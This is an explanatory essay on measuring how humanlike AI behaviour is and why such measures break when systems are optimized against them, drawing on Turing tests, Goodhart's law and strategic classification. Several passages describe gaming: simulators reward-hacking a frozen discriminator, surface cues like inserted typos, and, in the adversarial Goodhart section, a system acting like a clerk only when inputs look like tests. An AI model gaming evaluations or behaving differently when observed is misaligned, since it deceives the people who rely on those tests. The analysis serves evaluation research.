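# Which measures of humanlikeness stay valid when AI systems are optimized to score well on them

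## What the measures compare, and what optimization does to them

Humanlikeness is how closely an AI system's behavior resembles what people do in the same situation. In the oldest test of it, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if an evaluator cannot tell its answers from a person's. Today companies test chatbots on simulated customers, and social scientists use language models in place of human participants. Some AI safety proposals also rest on an imitation-based safety claim, the argument that a system is acceptably safe because its behavior or reasoning stays close to that of humans.

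In all of these cases, somebody wants to rely on a system because it acts like a person. For example, a firm might let a model process its invoices if the model handles them as the firm's clerks do, so the firm needs a test of whether the model does. The model's developer will know or can guess what the test is, and can train the model to do well on it. Whether a high score still means what it did before the training depends on the measure and on how hard the developer optimized for it.

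### Two distributions and four kinds of measure

Different clerks may handle the same invoice differently, so a system has to imitate a distribution of human behavior. The human reference distribution, P, gives the probability of each thing humans might do or write in a given context, and Q is the system's distribution in that context. A perfect imitator has Q equal to P in every context, so it makes the same mistakes humans make, and as often.

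A humanlikeness score depends on the context of the human text used for comparison. *Deep Persona* (Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) introduced a score, with a maximum of 1, for how well machine dialogue matches human dialogue on traits such as repetition and emotional vocabulary. One set of machine-written answers to mental-health questions scored 0.05 against everyday conversation and 0.79 against human experts' answers to the same questions. Both scores are correct, because "humanlike" has no value until the humans and their task are specified. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models that play the user's part in a conversation, accordingly compares each simulated user with real users in the same kind of task and makes no claim about human behavior in general.

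Researchers estimate how close Q is to P in four main ways. One is to ask a person or a language model to judge which outputs came from a human. The usual score is the win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which the judge mistakes the machine for the human. A judge guessing at random would produce a win rate of about 50%.

A trained discriminator is a classifier used in place of the judge. It learns from labeled examples to tell human outputs from machine outputs, and the system scores well when the classifier misclassifies them.

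Statistical divergences compare whole sets of outputs instead of single ones. For text, a fixed neural network usually turns each output into a vector, and the score is a distance between the set of human vectors and the set of machine vectors.

Trial-by-trial prediction comes from psychology. It compares a model's predictions with what a particular person chose on a given trial of an experiment, and the score is higher the more probability the model gave to that choice.

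### How far apart two distributions are

Behind all four kinds of measure stand two textbook quantities. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event. For a list of possible outcomes x it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is an average log-ratio of the two probabilities, and its value depends on which distribution supplies the average:

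KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x)/P(x)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose an invoice's total does not match the order, and a clerk can either query it or pay it.

| Humans (query, pay) | System (query, pay) | TV | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.10 | infinite | 0.105 |
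| 1.00, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | infinite |

KL(P‖Q) is infinite when the system never does something that humans sometimes do, and KL(Q‖P) is infinite when the system sometimes does something that no human does. TV is only 0.01 in the second case, yet over a thousand such invoices the system makes about ten payments that no clerk would have made. Somebody who wants a faithful model of clerks may care most about KL(P‖Q), while KL(Q‖P) is more useful for checking that the system will not do anything a clerk would never do.

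All of this is easy to calculate for invoices with two outcomes, but it can't be calculated directly for open-ended text, because nobody knows the probability that P assigns to a particular paragraph. We only have samples of what people wrote. The four kinds of measure work from such samples, and each leaves something out.

### Degrees of optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is any process that selects or trains a system for a higher score on a measure. It comes in very different strengths.

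Prompting is the mildest form of optimization. A developer writes a few versions of the instructions and keeps the one that scores best. Even this can make two scores diverge. When Hathidara and colleagues cut a simulated user's instructions down to a short topic phrase, its win rate with a language-model judge rose from 0.620 to 0.838 on one dataset, while its rated similarity to the real user fell from 0.213 to 0.189. The drop is small and may be partly noise.

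Next comes best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n outputs and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Here mathematics gives a firm limit on how far the pressure can move the system. Rank everything the base model might write by its score, and let u be an output's place in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Keeping the best of n multiplies the density of outputs at place u by n·u^(n−1). Average the logarithm of that factor over the outputs the program keeps, and the result is

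KL(best-of-n ‖ base) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. Researchers long treated this value as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The best of 16 draws is almost always the higher-scoring output, but the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n gets. In the same example, the divergence in the other direction, averaged over the base model's outputs, is 4.85 nats for n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases. For long texts, where the model almost never writes the same thing twice, the bound is close to exact.

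Suppose a base model imitates humans perfectly, so that Q equals P, and a program keeps the most "humanlike" of every 16 outputs according to some score. This selection moves the system away from P, with a divergence close to 1.84 nats and, for texts that never repeat, a total variation distance of about 0.78. Yet the system now outscores humans. If one fresh human output is ranked alongside the 16 candidates, each of the 17 is equally likely to rank highest, so the selected output beats the human one 16 times in 17, or 94% of the time. Beirami and colleagues give the general limit on this win rate as n/(n + 1).

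So a win rate far above 50% is evidence of distance from P. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that, in preliminary experiments, the model was rated "more human" than the real humans. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took this as a symptom of a gamed reward and capped the reward to discourage it.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give human text more probability, so it optimizes a likelihood score. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, a measure scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, repeating this for hundreds of steps. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from that model. The exact solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each output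 by e^(reward/β), up to a constant. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β at 0.1, the probability of a passing output relative to a failing one rises by a factor of about 22,000, whereas best-of-16 can make an output at most 16 times likelier than it was.

RL can optimize more strongly than best-of-16 sampling, and this difference matters when reading the literature. If the base model would write a bizarre reply once in 100,000 attempts, best-of-16 would produce it at most about once in 6,000, while RL can make it the standard reply.

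### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. Some measures hold up for a long time, so the popular version, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*), is too blunt to be of much use here. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures into four forms by mechanism, building on an earlier post by Garrabrant, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. They write G for the true goal and M for the metric that stands in for it, and they count as a Goodhart effect any case where optimization collapses the statistical relationship between the two.

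Regressional Goodhart is selection for luck. If M is G plus noise, the candidate with the highest M probably has both a high G and lucky noise. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, each with a true win rate of 40%, and collects 50 human judgments on each. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will show a win rate of around 53%, and the developer may announce that the system passes for human. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this effect occurs with every inexact metric. It is also the most benign of the four types, because the prompt with the highest score is still the best choice given the data, and a fresh set of judgments on that prompt will give an unbiased estimate of its true rate.

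Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, rewarded a simulator of chatbot users for fooling a discriminator that stayed frozen during training. Within 75 steps, the simulator reached the maximum reward by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. The discriminator had learned to separate real users from the original simulator, and what it learned did not apply to the simulator's later outputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) offers the rule of thumb that typical outputs are safe from this form of Goodhart, but optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. The failure can therefore appear late. In Garrabrant's mathematical illustration, drawing more samples and keeping the highest-scoring one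 improves both the metric and the goal at first, and the correlation stops mattering only when the number of samples is very large.

In causal Goodhart, M and G are correlated in ordinary data because of how the world produces them, but the optimizer changes M in a way that does not affect G. People who type in a hurry make typos, forget what they said earlier, and ask questions before thinking them through, so typos in natural text are a fair sign of a hurried human mind. A developer who has the model insert typos raises any score that relies on them without changing what the model decides. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a parallel case with answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to credit length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. Garrabrant distinguishes the causal form by the fact that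 it disappears when one only selects existing cases with high scores. For example, selecting human messages full of typos does find people who were in a hurry.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals, which may be the developer or the AI system itself. If the firm makes a 45% win rate a condition of the contract, the developer has a reason to reach it by whatever means is easiest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story of a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. A system with goals that differ from the firm's could treat invoices as a clerk would when they look like tests, and do something else with the rest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside in 2022 on the grounds that its models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Keeping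 the measure secret helps against weaker adversaries, but Garrabrant doubted that it would help against very capable ones.

More than one mechanism can affect scores in the same training run, and the remedies differ. Testing with new judges corrects for a prompt that scored well by chance, but not for inserted typos if the new judges also see typos as a human trait.

### Validity under pressure

A measure M is valid under pressure if optimization that raises its score also raises G, the property the score stood for. Whether this holds depends on how the developer raises M, so the same measure can be valid under best-of-16 sampling but not under RL.

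Validity under optimization also differs from the kind of validity that researchers usually check. Hathidara and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.70 between a language-model judge's ratings and those of human annotators, across three datasets and three models. That is decent agreement, and a good reason to use the judge to compare models that weren't trained against it. But it is weak evidence about a model trained for hundreds of steps to produce outputs that the judge rates highly.

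El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimizing the metric further doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal. If large errors are very rare, a very high score still has to come mostly from the property being measured. But if the errors have a long tail, the highest scores come mostly from error, so optimizing for high scores mostly selects for errors. The errors of neural networks that score text are plausibly long-tailed, since a few odd inputs can get near-perfect scores, but this can't be determined from the networks' performance on ordinary text.

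Gul and colleagues found that rewarding a simulator for naturalness, as scored by a frozen discriminator, made its conversations less natural than leaving the naturalness reward out of training. They counted a finished conversation as natural if at least one of three separate detectors gave it a 50% or higher chance of being human. Of the conversations from the simulator trained against the frozen discriminator, 11.3% passed, compared with 42.0% from the one trained without the naturalness reward.

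Nobody could have learned this from the reward, which was at its maximum. Testing whether a measure stays valid under optimization requires a separate measure of the same property that was not used in training, so experiments that optimize one score and track the others are valuable evidence. It also requires deciding what the property is, since a score that counts typos may remain a valid measure of typos under any amount of RL even if it stops being a valid measure of humanlikeness.

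## Cosmetic and substantive humanlikeness

Suppose the firm's invoice system decides whether to query or pay each invoice and writes a short note about it. Human clerks query 90% of the invoices that don't match the order, and 30% of their notes contain a typo. A system that pays every invoice and puts a typo in 30% of its notes matches the clerks' typo rate, but its total variation distance from them on decisions about mismatched invoices is 0.90.

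This system's humanlikeness is cosmetic: the similarity is confined to cues that an observer or a metric happens to use. Substantive humanlikeness is similarity in what the system chooses, how often, in which contexts and with which errors, including on tests nobody optimized for. To make this exact, let c(x) be the cues that a measure takes from an output x, and let c(P) and c(Q) be the distributions of those cues among humans and in the system. Then

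TV(c(P), c(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

because any event that one can describe in terms of the cues is also an event in terms of the full outputs. A difference in the cues therefore proves a difference in behavior, but a match in the cues proves nothing about the rest. Similarity is cosmetic when the left side is close to zero and the right side is large.

Whether typos are cosmetic depends on how the system is used. For example, a company that tests a spelling corrector on simulated customers relies on their typos, so those typos are substantive. Anyone who claims that a system is humanlike has to say which choices matter, preferably before looking at any scores.

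### Three test cases

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by its arithmetic, since it would never get a sum wrong. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. One of his sample answers, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is that 34957 + 70764 = 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and a person would get 105621 by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds.

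Whether such mistakes are cosmetic depends on where they occur. Suppose people get 2% of sums wrong when there are no carries and 20% when there are four, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A machine that errs at random on 11% of sums has the human error rate overall. But it makes too many mistakes on the easy sums and too few on the hard ones, so its answers differ from people's by a total variation distance of at least 0.09 on each kind. To be substantively humanlike at arithmetic, it would have to match people's error rate on each sum and the wrong digits they write. Turing thought that a fault in the machine would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake.

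He gave a second example in which a digital computer imitates a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine with slightly variable answers. When asked for π, the computer picks one of five values from 3.12 to 3.16, with a probability of 0.55 for 3.14 and less for the others. If the analyser gives those values with the same frequencies, the imitation is perfect for that question. But it may still fail to reproduce how the analyser's answers to different questions are related. If the analyser's error comes from a worn part, its answers for π and 2π will be off in the same direction, while the computer draws each answer independently, so its two answers will often be inconsistent.

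Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that could pass a conversation test by looking up its replies. A very large team first writes down every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence, using the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the cleverness in its replies belongs to the team. He conceded that the list might need some 10^1500 entries, more than there are particles in the universe. But he was arguing against the claim that sensible conversation is by definition enough for intelligence, and a counterexample to a definition only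 needs to be logically possible.

Philosophers still argue about the machine, nicknamed Blockhead, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes as a putative knockdown objection to the test. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, for example, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. We can judge how humanlike the machine is without settling that debate. As Block describes it, the table contains only sensible conversations, so it gets the frequencies of human responses wrong. Block himself points out that real people misread sentences, get bored and complain about the test. If the team added such conversations in human proportions, the table would be substantively humanlike for one hour, after which it would have no replies. Even during that hour, any claim that it reasons like a human would be false, since it does no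 reasoning.

Block's machine is infeasible only because there are so many possible questions. A test with 1,000 fixed questions needs a table with just 1,000 rows, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to memorize the answers. A short test with known questions therefore offers very little protection against memorization.

Suppose another model reads an invoice and prints "0.90, 0.10". Its win rate would be close to zero because nobody would mistake it for a clerk. But if the two probabilities are right for every kind of invoice, a program that samples its decisions from them will query and pay as the clerks do, and a trial-level score will show this. Block raised the same problem about intelligence when he noted that judges might reject a thinking machine for its "machinish style". The firm should prefer this model to the one with the well-placed typos, although it is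 humanlike only in this one decision.

### Gaming and improvement

Researchers who study strategic classification draw a similar distinction. They look at how people change their behavior when a classifier will decide something about them, such as whether they get a loan. *Strategic Classification* (2015) defines gaming as using methods that break no rule but give an unintended advantage, and treats the problem as a consequence of Goodhart's law. But some people respond to a classifier by becoming better borrowers, as the lender hoped.

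Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference in terms of cause and effect. Their example is a company that filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source software. If skill leads people to contribute, an applicant who contributes more to please the filter raises her score but not her skill, so she is gaming. If contributing builds skill, the same action improves both. The correlation between contributions and skill could look the same in either case. Formally, the improvement that a classifier f produces is

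I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the true quality, and Miller and colleagues say that f rewards gaming whenever I(f) is not above zero.

A hurried clerk may make typos and read only half the order, but only the partial reading helps produce the clerk's decisions. A developer who shows the system only what such a clerk would have read may change which invoices the system pays.

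It would be convenient if a measure were safe whenever it used only causes and unsafe whenever it used mere accompaniments, but Miller and colleagues show that this rule fails. In their example, a cause X raises the quality Y, and Y in turn raises a visible sign Z. The classifier scores only Z. People can change X by an amount a and Z by an amount b, at a cost of

½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²)

with the constants scaled so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The best response turns out to be a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁, so the quality changes by −C₁₂. When C₁₂ is zero, people change only the sign, which is pure gaming. At −0.5, changing both together is cheaper than the two changes separately, and the true quality rises by 0.5 even though the classifier never looks at its cause. At +0.5, it falls by 0.5.

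Prompting or training can produce some changes in a language model more easily than others. Inserting typos is among the easiest, so a reward for typos will mostly produce typos. Matching what thousands of people chose in thousands of different situations may be hard to do without modeling how people choose. If so, a score based on such choices would be safer to optimize, though this is a guess about what is easy to train and could be wrong for a particular model.

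Designers can't entirely avoid guessing about causal structure. According to Miller and colleagues, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) design scoring rules that lead people to put chosen amounts of effort into particular actions, but assume that the evaluator already knows which efforts help. Miller and colleagues prove that any general procedure for designing classifiers that reward improvement could also be used to work out which variables cause which, so designing these classifiers is at least as hard as working out the causes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) accepts that a designer has to assume something about the causal structure. A good correlation with human behavior is therefore not enough to show that a humanlikeness score is safe to optimize.

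### What the text contains and what readers extract

A judge may be unable to tell a machine's text from a person's for two reasons. The text may contain no information about who wrote it, or it may contain that information but the judge doesn't extract it. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout, and set out to separate the two.

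The texts were answers to the Strange Stories, a psychological test in which people read about a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding and explain what a character had in mind. Each of 3,824 human interrogators read one story with two answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Some had to pick the machine's answer and others the human's. The study used 119 pairs with answers from GPT-4 and 120 with answers from GPT-5, and the same models also served as interrogators.

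Zhao and colleagues report sensitivity (d′), which compares how often a judge says "the first one" when that is right with how often the judge says it when it is wrong. A judge who guesses has a d′ of 0, and a judge with a d′ of 1 and no preference for either position is right about 69% of the time. The percentages below are approximate conversions from d′, adjusted for GPT-4's strong preference for the first position.

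| Interrogator | Author of machine text | d′ when picking the machine | d′ when picking the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | GPT-4 | 1.36 (75%) | 1.10 (71%) |
| Humans | GPT-5 | 0.77 (65%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 (62%) | −1.11 (30%) |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 (85%) | 2.01 (84%) |

The figures for GPT-5 as interrogator are probably too low. With four judgments per position for each pair, the usual correction for perfect scores limits d′ to about 2.56, and GPT-5 was near that limit.

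The human judges missed most of the differences between GPT-5's answers and people's, but a simple classifier could usually tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 12 features of each pair of answers, such as length, typos, punctuation and repetition. It identified the human answer with an accuracy of 0.983 against GPT-4 and 0.925 against GPT-5. No judge of such pairs can be right more often than 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI answers. This limit is 50% when the distributions are identical, and an accuracy of 0.925 requires a TV of at least 0.61 between human and GPT-5 answers.

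The gap between the human judges' two scores, 0.77 and 0.27, supports the same conclusion. When exactly one answer in a pair is human, picking the human and picking the machine are logically the same task. The texts were also the same, so the gap can only come from the judges.

Zhao and colleagues fitted a second regression that predicts the judges' choices from the same features, to see where the judges went wrong. GPT-4's answers had been longer than people's, and judges rightly took length as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, but many judges still relied on length and gave too little weight to dense punctuation and the absence of typos, the cues that now helped identify the machine. Judges who frequently used chatbots did not rely on length in this way when they had to pick the machine.

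A failure of readout explains only part of the decline in human performance. The classifier's accuracy also fell, so GPT-5's answers were somewhat closer to human ones in these features. Familiarity may have helped GPT-5 judge its own text, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 judged its own text badly. When GPT-4 had to pick the human answer, it tended to choose the longer one and so picked the machine's about 70% of the time. A developer who used GPT-4 as the judge would have recorded a win rate of about 70% for text that a simple classifier recognizes as machine-written 98% of the time.

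The study did not tell the models to sound human, so it measured differences that existed without optimization pressure. Most of the 12 features are stylistic, and a developer could remove some punctuation and add typos in an afternoon. An accuracy of 0.925 therefore shows that the texts differ, but not that the models understood the stories differently from people.

Zhao and colleagues removed one clearly substantive difference from their study by keeping only correct answers, so that interrogators couldn't win by spotting mistakes. In the GPT-4 data, 295 of the 400 human answers were correct, compared with 119 of GPT-4's 120. That is a total variation distance of about 0.25 in correctness, which interrogators had no chance to notice. The discarded answers would have helped Turing's imaginary interrogator, who looks for a machine's "deadly accuracy".

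A judge's stated reasons are a poor guide to which cues it uses. Zhao and colleagues compared the interrogators' written explanations with the weights that predicted their choices. For GPT-5, the agreement was about 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, lower than for humans. For example, GPT-5 described greater detail as a sign of a machine, but in its choices greater detail counted toward the human.

### Changing the tone alone

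If cosmetic and substantive humanlikeness are separate, it should be possible to change one and leave the other roughly the same. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) comes close to testing this. Its score for humanlike tone, HumT, uses GPT-2, a small, old language model. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability after "He said" or "She said" and its probability after "It said". "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below. Chatbot answers scored higher on average than a large collection of web pages, although people wrote most of those pages. HumT therefore measures tone rather than human authorship, and Cheng and colleagues claim no more for it.

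They then trained a model to use less of this tone, a method they call DumT. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 500 pairs of answers from existing preference data, choosing pairs in which the answer people preferred also had the lower HumT score. The model's average HumT score fell significantly. Its score on RewardBench, which tests whether a model favors the better of two answers, rose from 0.65 to 0.70. A control model trained on 500 preference pairs chosen without regard to tone reached 0.68, so most of the gain came from training on preference data in general rather than from selecting pairs by tone.

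The benchmark average does not show large changes in both directions on individual parts of the benchmark. On one set of easy chat questions, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.12, and the control model's fell to 0.22. Cheng and colleagues suspect that parts of RewardBench reward style, because in one set of mathematics problems the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. Their study with human raters is better evidence that the answers stayed useful. For 500 prompts where the new model's tone was noticeably less human, raters preferred its answer 40% of the time and the original model's 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

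Five hundred examples were enough to remove much of the humanlike tone without making the answers noticeably worse for readers. Presumably a developer could add humanlike tone with about as few examples. Cheng and colleagues measured usefulness, not whether the model's choices moved closer to human choices, so their result shows that tone is separate from performance but only suggests that it is also separate from substantive humanlikeness.

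### A working test

Under this definition, a gain in humanlikeness can be tested on measures nobody optimized, and it is substantive to the extent that it also appears there. The shortened instructions in Hathidara and colleagues' experiment fail this test because the win rate rose but similarity to the real user did not. Turing's machine would fail if its developer had matched only the overall error rate and someone then checked how the errors varied with the number of carries.

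The extra measures have to use different cues. In Zhao and colleagues' first set of experiments, human judges and GPT-4 both relied heavily on length, so a system could have fooled both just by writing shorter answers. The measures also have to concern the same property. If a model gets better at predicting which invoices clerks query, its predictions about refunds or late deliveries should improve too, but its writing doesn't need to become more humanlike. A developer who uses the extra measures to choose the best-scoring version has begun to optimize for them.

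Under the behavioral definition used here, the distinction between cosmetic and substantive humanlikeness disappears if all behavior matches. If Q equals P in every context, no cue separates the two, so it makes no sense to call the similarity superficial. A system that matched people everywhere would be substantively humanlike, even if it were a lookup table. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, held a related view about language. He held that a robot that behaves in all the ways essential to a speaker has as good a claim to knowing the language as a person does, whatever its internal mechanism.

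No test covers all of a system's behavior. If a system behaves like a clerk on 1,000 randomly chosen invoices, we can be 95% confident that it deviates on fewer than about 0.3% of all such invoices, or 3,000 in a million. This assumes that the tested invoices are a fair sample of later ones and that the system treats both alike. Conversation has so many possible inputs that any test covers a negligible fraction of them, and a match is least informative on the inputs the system was optimized for.

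Turing ran a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict how it would respond to numbers they hadn't tried. Someone who could read the program could have predicted this easily, which is a reason to care how a system works even if one only wants to know what it will do.

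## Human judges

In the usual form of Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, and then decides which is the person. Both witnesses try to convince the interrogator that they are human. Many studies use a simpler version in which the interrogator judges whether a single witness is human. The three-party version is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

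Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this version with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had both conversations open side by side for up to five minutes, then gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

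Jones and Bergen mainly tested two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. For comparison, they added GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators, since people who can't tell it from a human are probably not paying attention.

| Machine witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both |
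|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

### What the persona prompt changed

The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied background, such as recent news and the instructions given to the human participants. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

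This character raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The model was the same in both conditions, so the whole gain came from the instructions. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona prompt as the best performer in an exploratory study with five prompts and seven models, which is a light form of optimization pressure. They then tested it on new interrogators, so luck in the selection can't explain the 73%.

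Much of the gain looks like surface humanization, since slang and a shy manner are matters of style. But the experiments compared whole prompts, so they didn't isolate the slang's contribution. Playing a character may also have changed what the model claimed to know. That character was invented, whereas psychologists' persona induction supplies facts about a real participant.

The interrogators' behavior suggests that style mattered a lot. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts most often concerned linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Their verdicts were most accurate when they cited other things, such as how a witness handled questions or a witness's ignorance of something any AI should know. Interrogators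 also did well when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

To test whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each with new Prolific participants. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Conversations were nearly three times as long. They count three systems that reached at least 50% when suitably prompted. GPT-4o and ELIZA never came close, so GPT-5 must have reached 50% in the longer games.

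### Why beating humans counts against equivalence

Jones and Bergen treat a win rate above 50% as a stronger result than a tie. It is stronger evidence that the machine can persuade people, but it is also evidence that the machine does not behave as people do.

Suppose P and Q were identical, so that the machine answered every message with the same probabilities as a human witness. Swapping the two witnesses would then change nothing the interrogator could see. If the machine were equally likely to be on either side of the screen, any interrogator would pick it as the human exactly half the time, however biased their way of deciding. The machine can be picked more than half the time only if it differs from people in some way that interrogators favor.

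A system's win rate can depend on what the judge knows, even when its distance from human behavior stays the same. The firm's clerks query 90% of mismatched invoices and pay the rest. A system that queried all of them would be at a total variation distance of 0.10 from the clerks. Suppose a judge sees one decision by a clerk and one by the system, and has to say which is the clerk's. The decisions differ only when the clerk pays, which happens 10% of the time, and when they match the judge has to guess. A judge who associates querying with clerks will pick the system when the decisions differ, giving it a win rate of 55%. A judge who has learned that the system never pays will pick the clerk, and the system's win rate will be 45%.

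A machine can be judged human more often than people are by being more typical than they are. The persona may have worked this way. If interrogators expect a stranger online to be young and casual, a model that always plays such a stranger will win votes that a formal 50-year-old loses. A single game contains only one sample of the machine's behavior, so someone would have to read many games to notice that it plays the same person every time.

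The win rate w also puts a lower limit on the distance between P and Q. If the two transcripts in each game are independent, then

TV(P, Q) ≥ (2w − 1)/2

This follows from comparing how often the judge picks the left-hand witness when the machine is on the left and when it is on the right. If the win rate is w, these two probabilities differ by 2w − 1. Switching from the first arrangement to the second takes two substitutions, a human for the machine on the left and the machine for a human on the right. Each substitution changes the probability of any event by at most TV(P, Q), so 2w − 1 is at most 2 TV(P, Q).

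GPT-4.5's 73% win rate therefore implies a TV of at least 0.23. It won 185 of 254 games, and the 95% confidence interval extends down to a win rate of about 67%, which would lower the limit to 0.17. ELIZA won 27% of its games against Prolific workers, which also implies a TV of at least 0.23. The two systems may still differ in how far they are from people, since both figures are only lower limits.

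The transcripts in these experiments weren't fully independent, because one interrogator questioned both witnesses and could ask one about something the other had said. The argument still works for whole games, where at least one of the two substitutions must change the distribution of games by at least 0.23. But part of that change may be in the interrogator's reactions, so 0.23 is not strictly a distance between the machine's writing and people's.

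The true distance can be much larger than this lower limit. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, people had to pick the human answer over GPT-5's. Their accuracy implied a total variation distance (TV) of only 0.05, less than a tenth of what the simple classifier's accuracy implied, so people failed mostly because they missed differences that were present in the answers.

Years earlier, game programmers had built a bot that was judged human more often than real people were. In the BotPrize, a contest based on the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*, players voted on whether each opponent was a person or a program. One of the 2012 winners mirrored other players' movements. Players voted it human about 52% of the time, while the real people averaged about 40%. The copied movements looked human because a person had just made them, although people don't normally mirror each other in a gunfight.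 This was an early case of surface humanization, because the bot gained votes without choosing its moves as a person would. A judge who knew about the mirroring could have exposed the bot by watching for copied movements.

### Why a tie doesn't prove equivalence

If a win rate above 50% counts against equivalence, a developer might aim for exactly 50%. But a model can reach that rate without being equivalent, because judges' errors can cancel out. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail because Finnish is less common in training data. They let it write its own role prompt, which asked for incomplete sentences, small hesitations and everyday expressions. They also told it how long the human's answer was so it could match the length.

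Interrogators' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model passed, but the nearly even split combined kinds of judgment that were more often wrong than right with kinds that were more often right. Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 judgments, made after individual questions, by the kind of evidence the interrogator relied on. They scored each group by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, so guessing would average 0. Judgments based on language scored −0.35. Those based on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, scored 0.14, and those based on the known limits of language models scored 0.29, though the 0.29 could be due to chance.

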